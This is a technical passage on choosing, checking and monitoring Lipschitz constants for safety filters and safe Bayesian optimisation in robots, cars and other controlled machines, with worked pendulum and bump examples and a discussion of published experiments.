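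Their algorithm uses these ranges for branch and bound, as described earlier for networks, and splits the region into boxes until its upper and lower bounds on the largest slope are close. The upper bound is a valid Lipschitz constant for the formula if the software rounds outward. An unknown length can be treated as another variable with its own range.

Interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide, because it treats every occurrence of a variable as independent. For x in [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1] for x − x² and [0, 1] for the equivalent formula x(1 − x), while the true range is [0, 0.25]. Rewriting the formula or splitting the domain into smaller boxes reduces the excess.

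Nugroho and colleagues avoid the formula for the matrix norm by adding up the squares of all the partial derivatives and taking the square root. This gives a valid upper bound, but it can be loose. For the whole pendulum step it gives 1.50 instead of 1.29, and a growth factor of about 3,200 instead of 174. They apply it only to the nonlinear part of a system, which for the pendulum is the single term with sin θ, so there the two methods give the same bound. Repeated equations in large systems also reduce the computation. In their motorway model, many segments obey the same equation, and the computer has to bound each distinct equation only once.

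### Subtracting the known physics

An engineer who knows the equations can find a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant of f − g than L(f) + L(g). Suppose the model g is the Euler step for a 1-metre pendulum with a time step of 0.05 seconds, and the true dynamics f are the same step with a length between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. Then f and g differ only in the gravity term, by a multiple of sin θ whose coefficient is at most 0.05 · 1.09 = 0.0545 in magnitude. The Lipschitz constant of f − g is therefore at most 0.0545, while L(f) + L(g) is 2.62, about 48 times as large.

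A certified bound for a network also becomes useful again when the network learns only what the known equations miss. Let g be the sum of the known equations and such a network, n. The error f − g is then the part of f that the equations miss, minus n. If physics limits the Lipschitz constant of the missing part to 0.0545 and a certificate limits that of n to 0.05, then by the triangle inequality the constant of the error is at most 0.1045. The inequality is as loose as before, but the bound is small because both terms are small.

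If the network has learned the whole dynamics, the engineer can instead compare partial derivatives, which keep the signs that norms discard. For angles within 0.1 radian of hanging, the derivative of the next velocity with respect to the angle is between −0.545 and −0.444 according to physics. Suppose bound propagation shows that the network's derivative is between −0.50 and −0.48. The derivative of the error is then between −0.065 and 0.056, whereas adding the largest absolute values of the two derivatives would give a bound of 1.045. The engineer has to repeat this comparison for every entry of the Jacobian and every box of the region, so the method is practical only for systems with a few dimensions.

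*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) derives a constant for the unknown part of a system in which the control input is an acceleration. An unknown error δₐ in the acceleration enters the next velocity multiplied by k(|v| + 1) and the time step, where v is the velocity and k a known factor. Differentiating with respect to v gives a constant of k · δₐ times the time step. With k = 1, an error of at most 0.5 and a step of 0.05, the constant is 0.025. Disturbances that are added to the state don't affect this slope, so the paper accounts for them through the measured errors at its data points. Both the constant and the treatment of added disturbances assume that the disturbances don't vary with the velocity. If δₐ depends on v, as air resistance would, the product rule adds another term.

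### Upper bounds from second derivatives

Without equations of motion, an engineer may still know that the slope cannot change abruptly. Suppose the Jacobian changes by at most K per unit of distance. If every point of a convex region lies within b of a sample at which the engineer has measured the Jacobian, then

L ≤ (largest measured Jacobian norm) + K · b.

This is a true upper bound obtained from samples. The engineer can apply it directly to f − g without bounding f and g separately.

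A log usually contains outputs rather than slopes. For a function of one variable, the difference quotient of two neighbouring samples is the average slope between them. If the samples are h apart and K bounds how fast the slope changes, the slope anywhere between them differs from this average by at most K · h/2. In the earlier bump example, all the quotients were 0.1 and the samples were 0.02 apart. With K = 10, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is correct because no bump of slope 5 can fit between the samples. With K = 2,000, which allows a smooth version of the bump, the bound of 20.1 is still valid but about four times too large for a constant of 5.1. Reducing K · h/2 to 0.5 at this K requires a spacing of 0.0005, or 2,001 samples.

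Noise of up to ē in each output adds up to 2ē/h to a quotient, as described earlier, so the total allowance is

K · h/2 + 2ē/h.

The allowance is smallest when the points in a pair are h = 2√(ē/K) apart, where it equals 2√(ē · K). For ē = 0.001 and K = 10, the best distance is 0.02 and the allowance is 0.2. Quotients from closer pairs make the bound worse, so even with denser data the engineer should use pairs about 0.02 apart or average repeated measurements.

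This approach replaces an assumed Lipschitz constant for the dynamics with an assumed Lipschitz constant K for their Jacobian. Estimating K from the largest change in the measured slopes would again give a value that is too small. The approach is still worthwhile if the samples are dense, because an error in K affects the bound in proportion to the spacing. For the pendulum, K is 0.4905, and samples every 0.1 radian add only 0.025 to the bound. If the true K were twice as large, the bound could be too low by at most 0.025. However, by the sample-complexity theorem described earlier, the number of samples needed for a small b still grows exponentially with the dimension.

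### Impacts, friction and noise

Some machines have no useful Lipschitz constant. Suppose the corridor robot coasts towards the wall at 1 metre per second and would rebound at half that speed. If it starts 9.99 centimetres away, it hits the wall just before the end of a 0.1-second time step and finishes the step moving backwards at 0.5 metres per second. If it starts 10.01 centimetres away, it finishes the step still moving forwards at 1 metre per second. The starting points differ by 0.2 millimetres and the final velocities by 1.5 metres per second, which gives a quotient of 7,500. Closer starting points on either side of 10 centimetres give even larger quotients.

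A soft bumper makes the constant finite, but the resulting bound may still be too large to be useful. For a 10-kilogram robot and a bumper with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the rate of change has a Lipschitz constant of √(100,000/10) = 100 per second in suitable units. The bound e^(L_F·T) for one step is then about 22,000.

The simplest remedy for this robot is to exclude contact. Its filter is supposed to prevent collisions, so the constant only has to hold for states and inputs that cannot lead to contact within the next step. A robot that has to grasp or walk needs a separate model and constant L for each *mode*, such as free motion and contact. The engineer then compares a new state only with logged states in the same mode. Near the boundary, where the mode is uncertain, the filter has to allow for both outcomes. If the line between states x and y crosses the boundary once,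 and the next state jumps by at most J there, their next states differ by at most L · ‖x − y‖ + J, where L is the larger of the two modes' constants.

Dividing the region also helps with functions that are steep only in places. In *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) computed separate constants for the terms of a barrier condition in each cell of a grid. The filter uses the largest constant among the cells the robot can reach within two control steps. In simulations of a narrow passage, the free space the filter required beyond the robot's own size fell from 0.97 to 0.34 metres. Most of this reduction came from a local bound on the error in the robot's estimated position, which alone lowered the figure to 0.45 metres. The constants are percentiles of sampled slopes. The thesis treats the 100th percentile as an upper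 bound, but this is correct only if the sample contains the pair of points with the steepest slope in the cell.

Dry friction is discontinuous in a different way. The friction force on a sliding block points against its motion, so it reverses when the velocity passes through zero. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the acceleration jumps by 9.8 metres per second squared at that point, and F has no Lipschitz constant. But friction slows both of two blocks down, so their speeds never move apart. A *one-sided* Lipschitz condition captures this:

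⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ γ · ‖x − y‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when F pushes the two states apart. Under this condition, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of e^(γT) in time T. For the speed of a block under plain dry friction, γ is zero, so the map from the speed at one control update to the speed at the next has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even though F is discontinuous. Nugroho and colleagues also compute one-sided constants, but only for differentiable functions.

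This remedy fails for stick-slip motion, which occurs when friction falls as sliding begins, so that a block speeds up once it starts to move. If the friction coefficient drops from 0.6 to 0.5 as the sliding speed rises from zero to one millimetre per second, γ is about 980 per second. The engineer then has to model sticking and sliding as separate modes or treat the whole friction force as a bounded disturbance.

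For a noisy system, the constant L has to describe f without the noise, and a separate bound E has to cover the noise. If noise of up to E affects both the logged step and the new one, the two next states differ by at most L · d + 2E, where d is the distance between the starting points. In the example where the logged step ended 8 centimetres from the wall, L was 1.5 and d was 0.03. Noise of up to 1 centimetre reduces the guaranteed clearance from 3.5 to 1.5 centimetres.

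Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, note that their safety proof also permits noise bounds that vary with time and input. The proof still works if another continuous, increasing function of d, starting from zero, replaces L · d as the limit on change over a distance d. This covers the square root, which has no Lipschitz constant near zero but never changes by more than √d over a distance d. It doesn't cover jumps, because the limit must shrink to zero with the distance.

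### Can an engineer know the constant?

All of these bounds start from something the engineer knows in advance, but researchers in *safe Bayesian optimisation* disagree about whether practitioners can know a Lipschitz constant. In this field, an engineer tunes a controller by running the machine with one setting after another, and no run may violate a safety constraint. The unknown function gives the safety margin for each setting, and an algorithm uses the earlier runs to decide which settings are safe to try next.

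The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, assumes a bound on a different quantity, the norm of the unknown function in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. The common squared-exponential kernel, s² · exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), is a bell-shaped hump of height s² and width ℓ. The RKHS contains all weighted sums of such humps, and limits of these sums. For f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), the squared norm is

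‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Rapid wiggles require large weights of opposite sign, which make the norm large.

A bound B on this norm implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B · s/ℓ, so B = 2, s = 1 and ℓ = 0.5 give 4. Sangeerth and colleagues use B to bound the constant of the model error without adding the constants of f and g. They fit the unknown dynamics by Gaussian process regression, which also provides a standard deviation for each slope. This standard deviation is s/ℓ before any data are collected and shrinks as measurements accumulate nearby. Multiplying it by the sum of B and a term for noise and confidence gives a limit on the error's slope that holds everywhere at once with a chosen probability.

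Fiedler and colleagues object that nobody knows how to obtain B, the upper bound on the RKHS norm. They reviewed the known ways of expressing an RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Numerical methods based on samples yield only lower bounds on the norm. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then find no new setting safe enough to try, and it is unclear what would count as large. In their simulations, a B that was too small led to many safety violations.

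In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) propose relying on a Lipschitz constant L and a noise bound E. A new setting at distance d from an earlier one counts as safe if the margin measured at the earlier setting, minus E and minus L · d, is non-negative. They argue that practitioners can interpret both numbers, since L limits how sensitive the result is to the setting. They don't want to estimate L by experiment, because each experiment would need a setting already known to be safe. They suggest deriving it from physics or high-fidelity simulation instead, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

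Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L and E are also unknown and that estimating L is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating an RKHS norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) had already made much the same objection in *PACSBO*. The objection is fair as a statement about estimation, and Fiedler and colleagues would be unlikely to dispute it, since they reject estimation too. The two groups disagree about whether engineers have enough prior knowledge to do without estimation.

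The Lipschitz constant L has a logical advantage over the bound B on the RKHS norm. Anyone who knows the kernel and a valid B can derive a valid L, but a valid L does not guarantee that a valid B exists. For example, sin θ has Lipschitz constant 1 but no finite norm for the squared-exponential kernel on any interval. Functions in that kernel's RKHS are so smooth that their values on an interval determine them everywhere, so one that matched sin θ on an interval would equal it on the whole line. This is impossible because the square of every function in the space has a finite integral over the line, and the square of a sine wave does not. Nonzero polynomials are excluded for the same reason. Functions in the space can approximate them arbitrarily well on a bounded region, but the norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. Sangeerth and colleagues test their controller on a Van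 der Pol oscillator and a Lotka–Volterra system, whose standard equations are polynomials, so strictly no value of B is valid for either.

Physics helps much less when the function describes the effect of a tuning parameter. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of the system x⁺ = ax, which converges to zero for a = 0.9999 and diverges for a = 1.0001. Starting from x = 1, the state after 100,000 steps is about 0.00005 in the first case and 22,000 in the second. One step has a Lipschitz constant of about 1 as a function of the state, but the final distance from zero has a constant of at least 110 million as a function of a. An engineer who knows the equations perfectly may therefore still find no usable L for tuning near the edge of stability. For this reason, Tokmak and colleagues also compute local norms on small regions around the settings already tried, whereas the safety proof of Fiedler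 and colleagues uses a single L for all the settings under consideration.

Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, computes their norms and takes one of the largest. In a test on 200 artificial functions, it underestimated the norm only twice. But the guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge amounts to assuming a prior distribution over functions. The test functions were also generated in a similar way to the random ones. On a real inverted pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller parameters in 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

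Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used prior knowledge to choose Lipschitz constants for a test on a real car. They tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra under two constraints. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and its rate of turn had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after an artificial disturbance. They rescaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1. For the first constraint, they used L = 4 when tuning one parameter and L = 10 when tuning three. With L = 4, this assumes that changing the parameter by a tenth of its range alters the worst deviation by at most 40 centimetres. The car violated neither constraint in 28 iterations.

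Menn and colleagues based these values on expert knowledge and simulation. For the simulations, they had estimated the constants from a grid of points and domain knowledge, so part of the evidence was again a maximum over samples, taken from a simulator rather than the car. They used a constant of 3 for the second constraint in simulation but 1.5 on the car, and they do not explain the lower value. A colleague reviewing the test plan could question this choice much more easily than an unjustified halving of an RKHS norm, because the constant has a plain meaning. At 1.5, changing one parameter by a tenth of its range can alter the peak rate of turn by at most 0.15 radians per second.

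## What happens when the constant is too small, and how to check

The car that Menn and colleagues tested violated neither constraint in 28 iterations, but this doesn't show that 1.5 was a large enough Lipschitz constant for its rate of turn. A constant that is too small invalidates the proof that there will be no accidents, but a machine can still run for a long time before it reaches a state where the error could lead to one.

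### Why nothing signals the error

A safety theorem guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove a typical one for problems such as a planetary rover crossing unfamiliar terrain. Each place on the map has a safety score that must not fall below a threshold. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, the measurement noise is suitably limited and the starting area is safe, then the rover stays on safe ground with a chosen probability. The user supplies L. The program multiplies L by distances and subtracts the results from estimated scores, and it does this in the same way whether L is right or wrong.

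Menn and colleagues call their guarantees deterministic because the guarantees cannot fail if the noise is bounded and L is valid. The term is correct, but it doesn't make L more likely to be valid.

A smaller L also gives the machine more freedom. The method of Murali and colleagues uses L twice. The rover estimates the score of a place by averaging measurements taken within a distance λ, then subtracts L · λ and a noise term to get a lower limit. A second place at distance d counts as safe if that lower limit, minus L · d, is at or above the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.1, the noise term is 0.05 and the estimated score is 0.4 above the threshold. With L = 2, the lower limit is 0.15 above the threshold, so places up to 0.075 away count as safe. With L = 1, the lower limit is 0.25 above the threshold, and the safe distance more than triples, to 0.25.

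Murali and colleagues report that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, without a violation. The number of safe states found is a sensible measure of success when L is valid, but an engineer who tunes L to increase that number will tend to lower L.

The same thing happens in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, whose method predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Its safety argument requires the true next state to lie in the predicted set. If L is too small, the sets are too small and may miss the true state. But smaller sets fit more easily inside the constraints, so the method allows the machine to operate in a larger region. The paper notes that too large an L ends exploration early. It advises starting from an overestimate and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable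 solution, while keeping L above the true value. The engineer can recognize a reasonable solution but can't tell whether L is still above the true value, so this procedure has no reliable stopping point.

An overestimate, by contrast, reduces performance. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), which optimises strings of zeros and ones under safety constraints, reports that with one setting, an overestimated constant kept the safe region from reaching the constraint boundary, and progress stalled. Modifying the constant prevented this under the recommended setting. Researchers can detect when such a correction goes too far on a benchmark by counting unsafe evaluations, but an engineer working on a real machine would notice stalled progress long before learning that the correction was too strong.

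*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) ran an exploration algorithm on the function e^(−x) + 0.05 with several values of the Lipschitz constant L, and found that values that were too low or too high could slow exploration. The constant only helped to choose which points to explore, while a separate statistical model determined which points were safe, so a low constant could not enlarge the safe set.

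### The bump reaches the filter

In the earlier bump example, the model error was 0.1x plus a narrow bump centred at 0.51. Samples spaced 0.02 apart missed the bump, so the estimated Lipschitz constant was 0.1 instead of 5.1.

Suppose the robot is about to enter the state x = 0.51, and its plan can tolerate a model error of 0.06. The nearest samples are at 0.50, where the error is 0.050, and at 0.52, where it is 0.052. From the sample at 0.50, the filter calculates that the error at 0.51 is at most

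0.050 + 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.051,

and it passes the input. The actual error is 0.051 + 0.025 = 0.076, which exceeds the margin by 0.016.

How large would the constant have had to be for the filter to refuse? The filter passes an input as long as its constant is no larger than

break-even constant = (margin − error at the data point) / distance.

In this example, the filter passes the input for any constant up to (0.06 − 0.05)/0.01 = 1.0. An engineer who had multiplied the estimate by a safety factor of ten would have entered exactly 1.0, and the filter would still have passed the input. With the true constant of 5.1, the error bound would have been 0.101 and the filter would have rejected the input.

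A test drive could easily miss the problem. With a margin of 0.06, the filter passes inputs only for x up to about 0.6. The actual error exceeds the margin there only when x is between about 0.507 and 0.513, so a test at 100 random positions between 0 and 0.6 has about a 34 per cent chance of finding no violation.

### Experiments with a value that is too low

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a false regularity assumption leads to unsafe decisions. They understated the bound B on the function's RKHS norm, which is related to the Lipschitz constant, rather than the Lipschitz constant itself.

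Fiedler and colleagues ran the SafeOpt algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, using fresh noise each time. SafeOpt predicts the unknown function with a Gaussian process and surrounds the prediction with an uncertainty band. In the theory, the width of this band depends on B, but many implementations use two standard deviations instead. The table compares both choices with their proposed rule, which uses only a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound for safety. Final performance is how far the value at the chosen setting exceeds the safety threshold, as a share of what the best possible setting achieves.

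| Method | Unsafe runs on the worst function (of 10,000) | Unsafe runs on average | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz rule | 0 | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

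For B = 2.5, the stated probability of staying safe was 99 per cent, but on the worst function more than 13 per cent of the runs were unsafe. The low value also looked better than the true one on both performance measures, cutting the share of runs that never got started from 30 to 3 per cent and raising final performance by six percentage points.

The guarantee applies to each function separately, so an average over functions can hide a failure. Over all 100 functions, 0.859 per cent of the runs with B = 2.5 were unsafe, which is within the promised 1 per cent. Someone who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. This matters to an engineer because they have only one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

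Counting unsafe runs also underestimates how often the assumption fails, because an algorithm makes an unsafe decision only if it relies on the band at a point where the band is wrong. In a separate test with 100 random measurements per data set, Fiedler and colleagues found that a band of two standard deviations missed the true function at one or more points in 27 per cent of the data sets on average.

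The Lipschitz rule had no unsafe runs, but this test doesn't show what happens when L is too small. Fiedler and colleagues knew the functions, which had a single input, so they set L 10 per cent above the largest slope they computed on a fine grid.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2021) includes an experiment that understates the Lipschitz constant. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a random reward. Its *regret* is the average reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. The experiment has six options on a line. The best one, at 0.997, pays 0.2005 on average. Its neighbours, 0.001 away on either side, pay only 0.0005, so the Lipschitz constant is 200. The second-best option, far away at 0, pays 0.1.

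The option at 0.997 is on another narrow bump in the reward. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the rewards of neighbouring options imply that its reward is at most about 0.0006, so the algorithm keeps choosing the option at 0 and loses about 0.1 in reward per round. Over 50,000 rounds, its regret grew almost in proportion to time. With the correct constant, regret grew only logarithmically, and assuming no Lipschitz limit worked about as well.

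A fourth version re-estimated the constant after every round from the largest difference quotient. It did even worse than the version that fixed the constant at 0.1. Because the estimate was too low, the algorithm rarely tried the best option and so rarely collected the data that would have raised the estimate.

In a bandit problem, underestimating the Lipschitz constant reduces reward. In a safety filter, the same error means the filter does not keep the machine out of regions where the dynamics change faster than the constant allows, because it does not identify them as dangerous. The machine may therefore enter such a region, and the measurement used to correct the constant may be the same one that records the safety violation.

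### Guarantees that degrade instead of vanishing

Some results still hold, at least in part, when the Lipschitz constant is too small. The prediction method LACKI estimates a constant L̂ from the data, and the error bound Calliess proves for it holds even if L̂ is below the true constant L.

At a distance ρ from the nearest data point, this bound is

(L̂ + L) · ρ + λ/2 + ē.

Over this distance, the prediction changes by at most L̂ · ρ and the true function by at most L · ρ. The last two terms allow for noise. A low estimate therefore makes the predictor too flat but leaves the bound valid. The bump example has no noise, so the bound at x = 0.51 is (0.1 + 5.1) · 0.01 = 0.052. LACKI predicts 0.051 and the true value is 0.076, so the error is 0.025, which is within the bound.

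However, LACKI also computes an uncertainty, which is half the gap between the highest and lowest values that a function with constant L̂ could take at the new point. With L̂ = 0.1, the samples on either side leave only one possible value at 0.51, so the computed uncertainty is zero. This is wrong, and an engineer can't calculate the theorem's correct bound instead because it contains the unknown L.

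The theorem requires the true function to have a finite Lipschitz constant and the noise to be bounded. The error shrinks to the noise level only if the data fill the whole domain and L̂ stays bounded.

Filling the domain with samples can take a great deal of data. Calliess gives a formula for a sufficient number of noise-free samples drawn uniformly at random. With L = 5.1 and one input, about 4,700 samples keep the error below 0.02 everywhere with 95 per cent probability. With six inputs, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁷.

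Calliess also proves that if a system's inputs stay in a bounded region and LACKI learns from every step as the system runs, the error in predicting the next step eventually falls to the noise level, even with an estimated constant. This is useful for a controller that is allowed to make mistakes at first, but it isn't enough for a safety filter, which has to be right the first time the system reaches a state.

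A similar argument bounds how far the error can exceed the margin when a filter's constant is too low. Suppose the filter passes an input because e + L̂ · d is within the margin, where e is the error at the data point and d is the distance from it. The true error is at most e + L · d, so it exceeds the margin by at most (L − L̂) · d. In the bump example, this bound is 0.05, and the actual excess was 0.016. The engineer does not know L but can control d. If the filter in that example also rejected any input more than 0.001 from a data point, the error would exceed the margin by at most 0.005. This bound applies only to a single step, because errors in the constant compound over a longer horizon.

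### Checking a value before using it

A check of a Lipschitz constant should start with the inequality that uses it. The engineer writes down which function the constant is for, the region where it must hold and the norm, then compares these with how the constant was obtained.

The aircraft-wing filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* shows why this is worthwhile. Its bound compares the current step with a stored one and assumes that the same gust acts in both. But the paper simulated the stored step under one gust, and the current gust is unknown. If the two gusts differ, the next states can differ by an additional T · L_d times the difference between them, where T is the length of the step and L_d is the Lipschitz constant of the rate of change with respect to the gust. The filter's bound omits this term, so it can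 fail even if the constants for the state and the input are correct.

The norm in this filter also changes between two steps. The paper divides each output component by its typical size when estimating the constants, but does not multiply by that size again when checking a single component. This makes the filter more cautious if the typical size is below 1. In the paper's simulations, the wing's pitch velocity was typically about 0.15 radians per second, so the slip is probably harmless there. In degrees per second, the typical size would be about 9, and the calculated effect on that component would be about nine times too small.

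The next thing to check is where the constant came from. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) assumes a known Lipschitz constant and says it can generally be approximated from data. Murali and colleagues also assume that L is known, and say it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternative. Neither remark is wrong, but alongside the theorem they could lead a reader to use an estimate where the proof needs an upper bound. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) is more careful and says that finding such an upper bound is "not trivial" in practice.

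A simple test is whether the procedure would have given a larger number if the function had been steeper where nobody took data. A derivation from physical limits passes this test if those limits would have allowed the steeper function. The largest quotient computed from logged data fails it, with or without a safety factor. The engineer should also find out whether anyone lowered the number after seeing how the filter performed, and what justified the change.

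Sometimes the constant is estimated from similar machines. For bandits, Park and colleagues propose estimating it in each of many earlier tasks, taking a value near the top and adding a margin to reduce the risk of an underestimate. Their guarantee assumes that a known share of the earlier tasks had constants close to the largest possible one. They avoid using the maximum estimate because noise can make it far too large, which hurts performance in a bandit problem. For a fleet of robots, I would use the maximum because an underestimate is worse there.

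If the source of the assumed constant leaves room for doubt, the break-even constant shows how much that doubt matters. The filter can record it for every input it passes, with almost no extra computation. If one data point is enough to justify an input, the input's break-even constant is the largest among the data points. The aircraft-wing filter requires every selected neighbour to pass, so it uses the smallest among those neighbours. The lowest value recorded over a day of driving is the largest true constant for which all of that day's decisions were justified.

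With this check, an engineer only has to judge whether L could be larger than the lowest break-even constant, which is often easier than estimating L. The engineer may not know how fast the model error can change but still be sure that it cannot change by 50 centimetres over a distance of one centimetre. That is enough if the lowest break-even constant is 50. If it is 1.0, as in the bump example, the engineer would have to rule out a change of one centimetre per centimetre, and a seam in the floor makes that hard.

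The break-even constant, the largest value at which the check still passes, varies widely between filters. Suppose the aircraft-wing filter compares two states that differ by 0.002 in some component, with the same input and a margin of 0.003. At 1,000 updates per second, the break-even constant for that component is 500 per second. With a delay of eight steps, it falls to 62.5. Predictions over many steps leave much less room for error in the constant. With an error of 0.01 per step, a horizon of 20 steps and a margin of 0.5, the break-even constant is about 1.088, which is less than 4 per cent above an engineer's estimate of 1.05.

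### Searching for steep pairs

The engineer can then try to prove the value wrong, which is easier than estimating the constant because one pair of points with a quotient above the value is enough. In the bump example, a measurement at 0.51, paired with the sample at 0.50, gives a quotient of 2.6. That is about half the true constant, but it refutes both the estimate of 0.1 and the tenfold value of 1.0. About 400 random test points would refute 1.0 with 95 per cent probability.

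A targeted search needs fewer points. Good places to look are where the filter passed inputs with low break-even constants, and where physics suggests a sudden change, such as at a seam, a reversal of direction or the limit of a motor. The test should also vary the inputs independently of the state, since they rarely vary that way in a normal log. The two points in each pair should be close together, but far enough apart for the change to stand out from the noise.

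The search must itself be safe, which is why Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L by experiment. But some steep places can be tested safely elsewhere. If a seam in the floor causes the model error, the engineer can drive over a similar seam in the middle of an empty hall, where an error of 8 centimetres does no damage. The engineer can also search without risk in a detailed simulator. A steep pair found there refutes the value only for the simulator, but the engineer then knows where to test the machine.

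If the search finds nothing, that is some evidence for the value, but the search may have been too weak. In Goodfellow's staircase, for example, hundreds of thousands of samples can miss every steep ramp.

### Monitoring quotients in operation

Every step of normal operation adds a data point, so the filter can continue the search while it runs. Calliess gives an update rule that compares each new point with all the earlier ones and raises the estimate if it finds a larger quotient. A monitor can use the same comparison to test a fixed value. If the noise in each output is at most ē, a pair of points refutes L when

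(‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ − 2ē) / ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ > L.

A robot that logs ten steps per second collects 36,000 points in an hour. Comparing every pair of points means computing about 650 million quotients, which an ordinary computer can manage. If L is the constant of f − g, the engineer has to recompute the stored errors after retraining the model.

An alarm means that either L or the noise bound is too small. For example, a faulty sensor's error can exceed the noise bound and produce a huge quotient between two nearly identical states. The engineer has to find out which assumption failed, but in both cases the guarantee no longer applies.

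The absence of a violation is much weaker evidence. A robot that always passes the bump at 0.50 and 0.52 will record a quotient of 0.1 however long it runs. Monitoring therefore can't confirm a value of L, even though it can refute one, and a filter that keeps the machine in familiar places makes a refutation less likely. A running estimate should not replace L in the safety proof either, because it reflects only the pairs that the machine has visited.

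The alarm may also come too late. If the robot moves straight from 0.50 to 0.51, the monitor calculates the quotient of 2.6 only after the error has exceeded the margin. If the robot instead moves in steps of 0.001, it enters the bump at 0.505 and reaches 0.506 with an error of 0.0556, still within the margin of 0.06. The quotient between those two points is already 5.1, so a filter that stops at the first refutation would have prevented the breach.

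Some methods provide further tests. As data arrive, Murali and colleagues calculate a new range for each place's safety score and keep only the part that lies within all the earlier ranges. If L is too small, the ranges are too narrow and may not overlap. A lack of overlap would be evidence that L is too small or the noise assumption is wrong, although there is a small probability of it happening when both are correct.

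A measurement below the safety threshold is harder to interpret because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, noise can push the measured value below the threshold even when the true value is safe. An emergency stop would then be a false alarm. They suggest subtracting twice the noise bound, instead of once, when deciding which settings are safe. The true value at a permitted setting then lies above the threshold by at least the noise bound, so noise alone cannot push a measurement below it. This reduces performance somewhat, but it also means that any measurement below the threshold proves that an assumption is false, a benefit they don't mention.

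### After a refutation

Once a steep pair has shown that L is too small, the filter needs a fallback that does not depend on L. When an input fails the safety check, the aircraft-wing filter applies a conservative default input or retrains its controller. But the check is then unreliable, and so is any backup trajectory that the filter calculated with the old constant. For the corridor robot, braking is a better fallback, provided that the engineer has measured the stopping distance directly and kept enough reserve.

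The engineer has to prepare this fallback in advance. If the filter switches to a larger constant while the robot is moving, it may find no permitted input, because the robot has already reached a state that the filter would have ruled out with the larger constant.

A quotient that exceeds L is only a lower bound on the true constant, so replacing L with it may still give a value that is too small. In the bump example, this would raise the constant from 0.1 to 2.6, when the true value is 5.1. To get a valid value, the engineer has to find the cause of the steep pair and work out how steep it could be at worst. If the cause is a seam, its height and the size of the wheels may give a limit.

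Knowing the cause also helps decide where the larger constant must apply. The engineer can confine it to the area around the seam only if there is reason to believe the rest of the floor is smooth. If the old constants for other areas came from the same log and method, the refutation is evidence against them too.

Every earlier decision whose recorded break-even constant is below the new value has lost its justification, even if nothing went wrong at the time. If there are many such decisions, the machine needs denser data or larger margins before it returns to service. If the new constant for f − g is 1 or more, the trusted domain of Knuth and colleagues no longer exists for any radius, and the engineer has to improve the model or choose another method.
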